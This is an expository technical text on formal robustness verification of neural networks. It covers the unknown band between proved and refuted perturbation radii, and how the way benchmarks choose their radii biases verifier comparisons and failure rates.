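For a given input, let a be the largest radius at which a verifier has proved robustness, and b the smallest radius with a known counterexample. The input's status is unknown only between a and b. Almost every input is proved robust at a very small radius and refuted at a very large one, so a plot of the proved, refuted and unknown shares against the radius tends to show an unknown band between the proved and refuted regions. The band extends to large radii if the search for counterexamples is weak, as it was for SYMPHONY.

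Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) published an early plot of this kind in *Knowing When to Stop*. Their network reads an image of one to three handwritten digits and outputs the digits in order. They tested whether a perturbation could make the output longer than the correct sequence, rather than whether it could change the class. A mixed-integer solver, given 30 minutes per image, proved that the output could not become too long at small radii, but it timed out as the radius grew. An attack found violations at large radii. At radii in between, a large share of the images remained unresolved.

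Bosman and colleagues drew similar bands in 2025 for networks trained on MNIST and on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. They call b − a the verification gap. The area of the unknown band equals the average gap, so it measures how much of a robustness curve remains undecided. The table gives some of their results on test images. The last column counts images for which at least one query between a and b ended in a time-out or an error.

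| Network and training method | Mean proved radius | Average gap | Images with an unanswered query |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_nn, FGSM | 0.174 | 0.003 | 31% |
| convSmall (MNIST), DiffAI | 0.149 | 0.006 | 73% |
| convSmall (MNIST), PGDK | 0.159 | 0.037 | 98% |
| convMedG (MNIST), PGDK at 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 99% |
| GTSRB_7_1024, PGD | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% |

FGSM, PGD and PGDK train the network on attacked inputs, while DiffAI trains it on computed bounds. On the GTSRB network, the average gap is almost twice the mean proved radius, so robust accuracy is very uncertain at the radii that matter most. Bosman and colleagues attribute the unanswered queries to the difficulty of verification near the radius where the result changes from robust to violated. But their search concentrated its queries there, so the number of unanswered queries alone does not show that queries elsewhere would have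 been easier.

The two convSmall networks show how the unknown band can distort a comparison. Based on proofs alone, the mean critical radius is 0.010 higher with PGDK training than with DiffAI. With the gaps included, the mean lies between 0.149 and 0.155 for DiffAI and between 0.159 and 0.196 for PGDK, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.047. Comparing only proven radii can therefore make a network that is easy to verify look almost as robust as one that is much more robust but hard to verify.

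The width of the band also depends on the verifier. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested perturbations that may change up to five pixels by any amount, rather than perturbations bounded in the maximum norm. On fully connected networks, its verifier proved robustness for 87.2% of the candidate queries, while the strongest earlier tool proved 42.5%. For at least 44.7% of the queries, the network was therefore robust but the earlier tool could not prove it. With the earlier tool, counting every unproved query as vulnerable would have given a robustness figure less than half as high as the newer tool could prove.

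### How benchmark makers set the radii

A benchmark with one radius for all images may contain few queries that distinguish one verifier from another. Bunel and colleagues therefore used seven radii per network in their Robust MNIST sets. The full network has 1,000 queries with radii from 0.14 to 0.175, and a smaller version has 1,200 with radii from 0.11 to 0.14. The full network's radii are larger because it is more robust. Varying the radius let them produce queries of different difficulty on a network small enough for each linear program to run quickly. But the largest radius in each set is only about 25% above the smallest, and if an image's critical radius ε* lies outside this range, all seven of its queries fall on the same side of ε*.

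Another option is to choose a radius for each image. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, did this for CIFAR-10 networks by binary search. They used BaBSR, a verifier by Bunel and colleagues that splits on neurons, and kept only queries that BaBSR proved or that timed out. They sorted the resulting 1,666 queries by BaBSR's running time:

- 467 easy queries, solved within 800 seconds
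- 773 medium queries, solved in 800 to 2,400 seconds
- 426 hard queries, which took longer than 2,400 seconds or reached the limit of 3,600.

Because Lu and Kumar discarded queries with a known counterexample, their benchmark measures almost only the robust side of the peak.

The OVAL21 benchmark sets each image's radius by combining the results of two searches. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) explains that with the same radius for every image, some queries are easy for all verifiers and others are too hard for any of them. One search finds the largest radius at which an attack fails. The benchmark's radius is one third of the smaller result plus two thirds of the larger. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the same rule for the following year.

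This rule can put a query on either side of ε*. Suppose the other search gives 0.6ε* and the attack search gives 1.04ε*. The chosen radius is then 0.89ε*, so the query is robust. If a weaker attack fails up to 1.3ε*, the chosen radius becomes 1.07ε* and the query is violated.

Radii chosen for one network may not suit another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same test images by critical radius on each of their 12 networks. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.39, where 1 means an identical order.

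Benchmark makers can also choose radii first and then filter the queries with linear bounds, as for CIFAR-100 in the 2026 competition, or adjust them until an attack fails, as for ml4acopf. A bound filter removes robust queries at small radii, and an attack filter removes most violated queries well above ε*. Using both would leave mainly queries near the critical radius, plus any others on which the bound or attack is weak.

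### What selection does to comparisons and failure rates

Selecting queries with one verifier affects how that verifier compares with the others. The table gives each verifier's average time in seconds on Lu and Kumar's three sets. One of the verifiers is a version of BaBSR in which a trained graph neural network chooses the splits.

| Set | BaBSR | MIPplanet | Learned splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
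| Easy | 545 | 1,499 | 273 |
| Medium | 1,370 | 2,241 | 592 |
| Hard | 3,128 | 2,251 | 1,577 |

Lu and Kumar chose the queries using BaBSR's results, so they warn that its time-out rates on the easy and medium sets are not comparable with those of other methods. The selection also affects the average times, because BaBSR always takes at most 800 seconds on an easy query and at least 2,400 on a hard one, whereas MIPplanet, the mixed-integer solver from the margin experiment, can take any time up to the limit on either. MIPplanet is almost three times slower than BaBSR on the easy set but faster on the hard one.

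MIPplanet's average time and time-out rate barely change between the medium and hard sets. Much of the difference in difficulty between those sets is therefore specific to BaBSR. Learned splitting halves BaBSR's time even on the easy set, where the selection favours BaBSR and so cannot explain the improvement.

Even without such bias, the choice of radii can change which verifier ranks first. On the smaller Robust MNIST network, Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSR was far ahead of MIPplanet on easy queries but slightly behind on the hardest, so a benchmark of only easy queries would not have shown BaBSR's weakness. They suspect that BaBSR's estimates of which neuron to split become less reliable after many splits.

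Removing easy queries makes the differences between verifiers look larger. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the 2026 competition, a tool gets ten points for each proof or counterexample and none for a time-out. Its score on a benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's. Suppose two tools both solve 80 easy queries, and the first solves 15 of another 20 while the second solves 5. The second tool scores 89, but it would score 33 if the proposer dropped the 80 easy queries. Each benchmark has the same weight in the final total, so dropping easy queries can affect the overall ranking.

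Proposers still have good reason to filter queries. The time limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours, enough for 216 queries at 100 seconds each, and a query that every tool solves does not help compare them. But the filtered queries are not a random sample of robustness queries. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, so even the full collection may not represent the queries users need to answer.

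Readers can therefore infer little about typical difficulty from such a benchmark's failure rates unless they know how many queries the filter removed. For example, α,β-CROWN left 20% of the CIFAR-100 queries unanswered in 2026. Assuming the filter removed only easy queries, the failure rate before filtering would have been 10% if it removed half of the original queries and 2% if it removed nine tenths.
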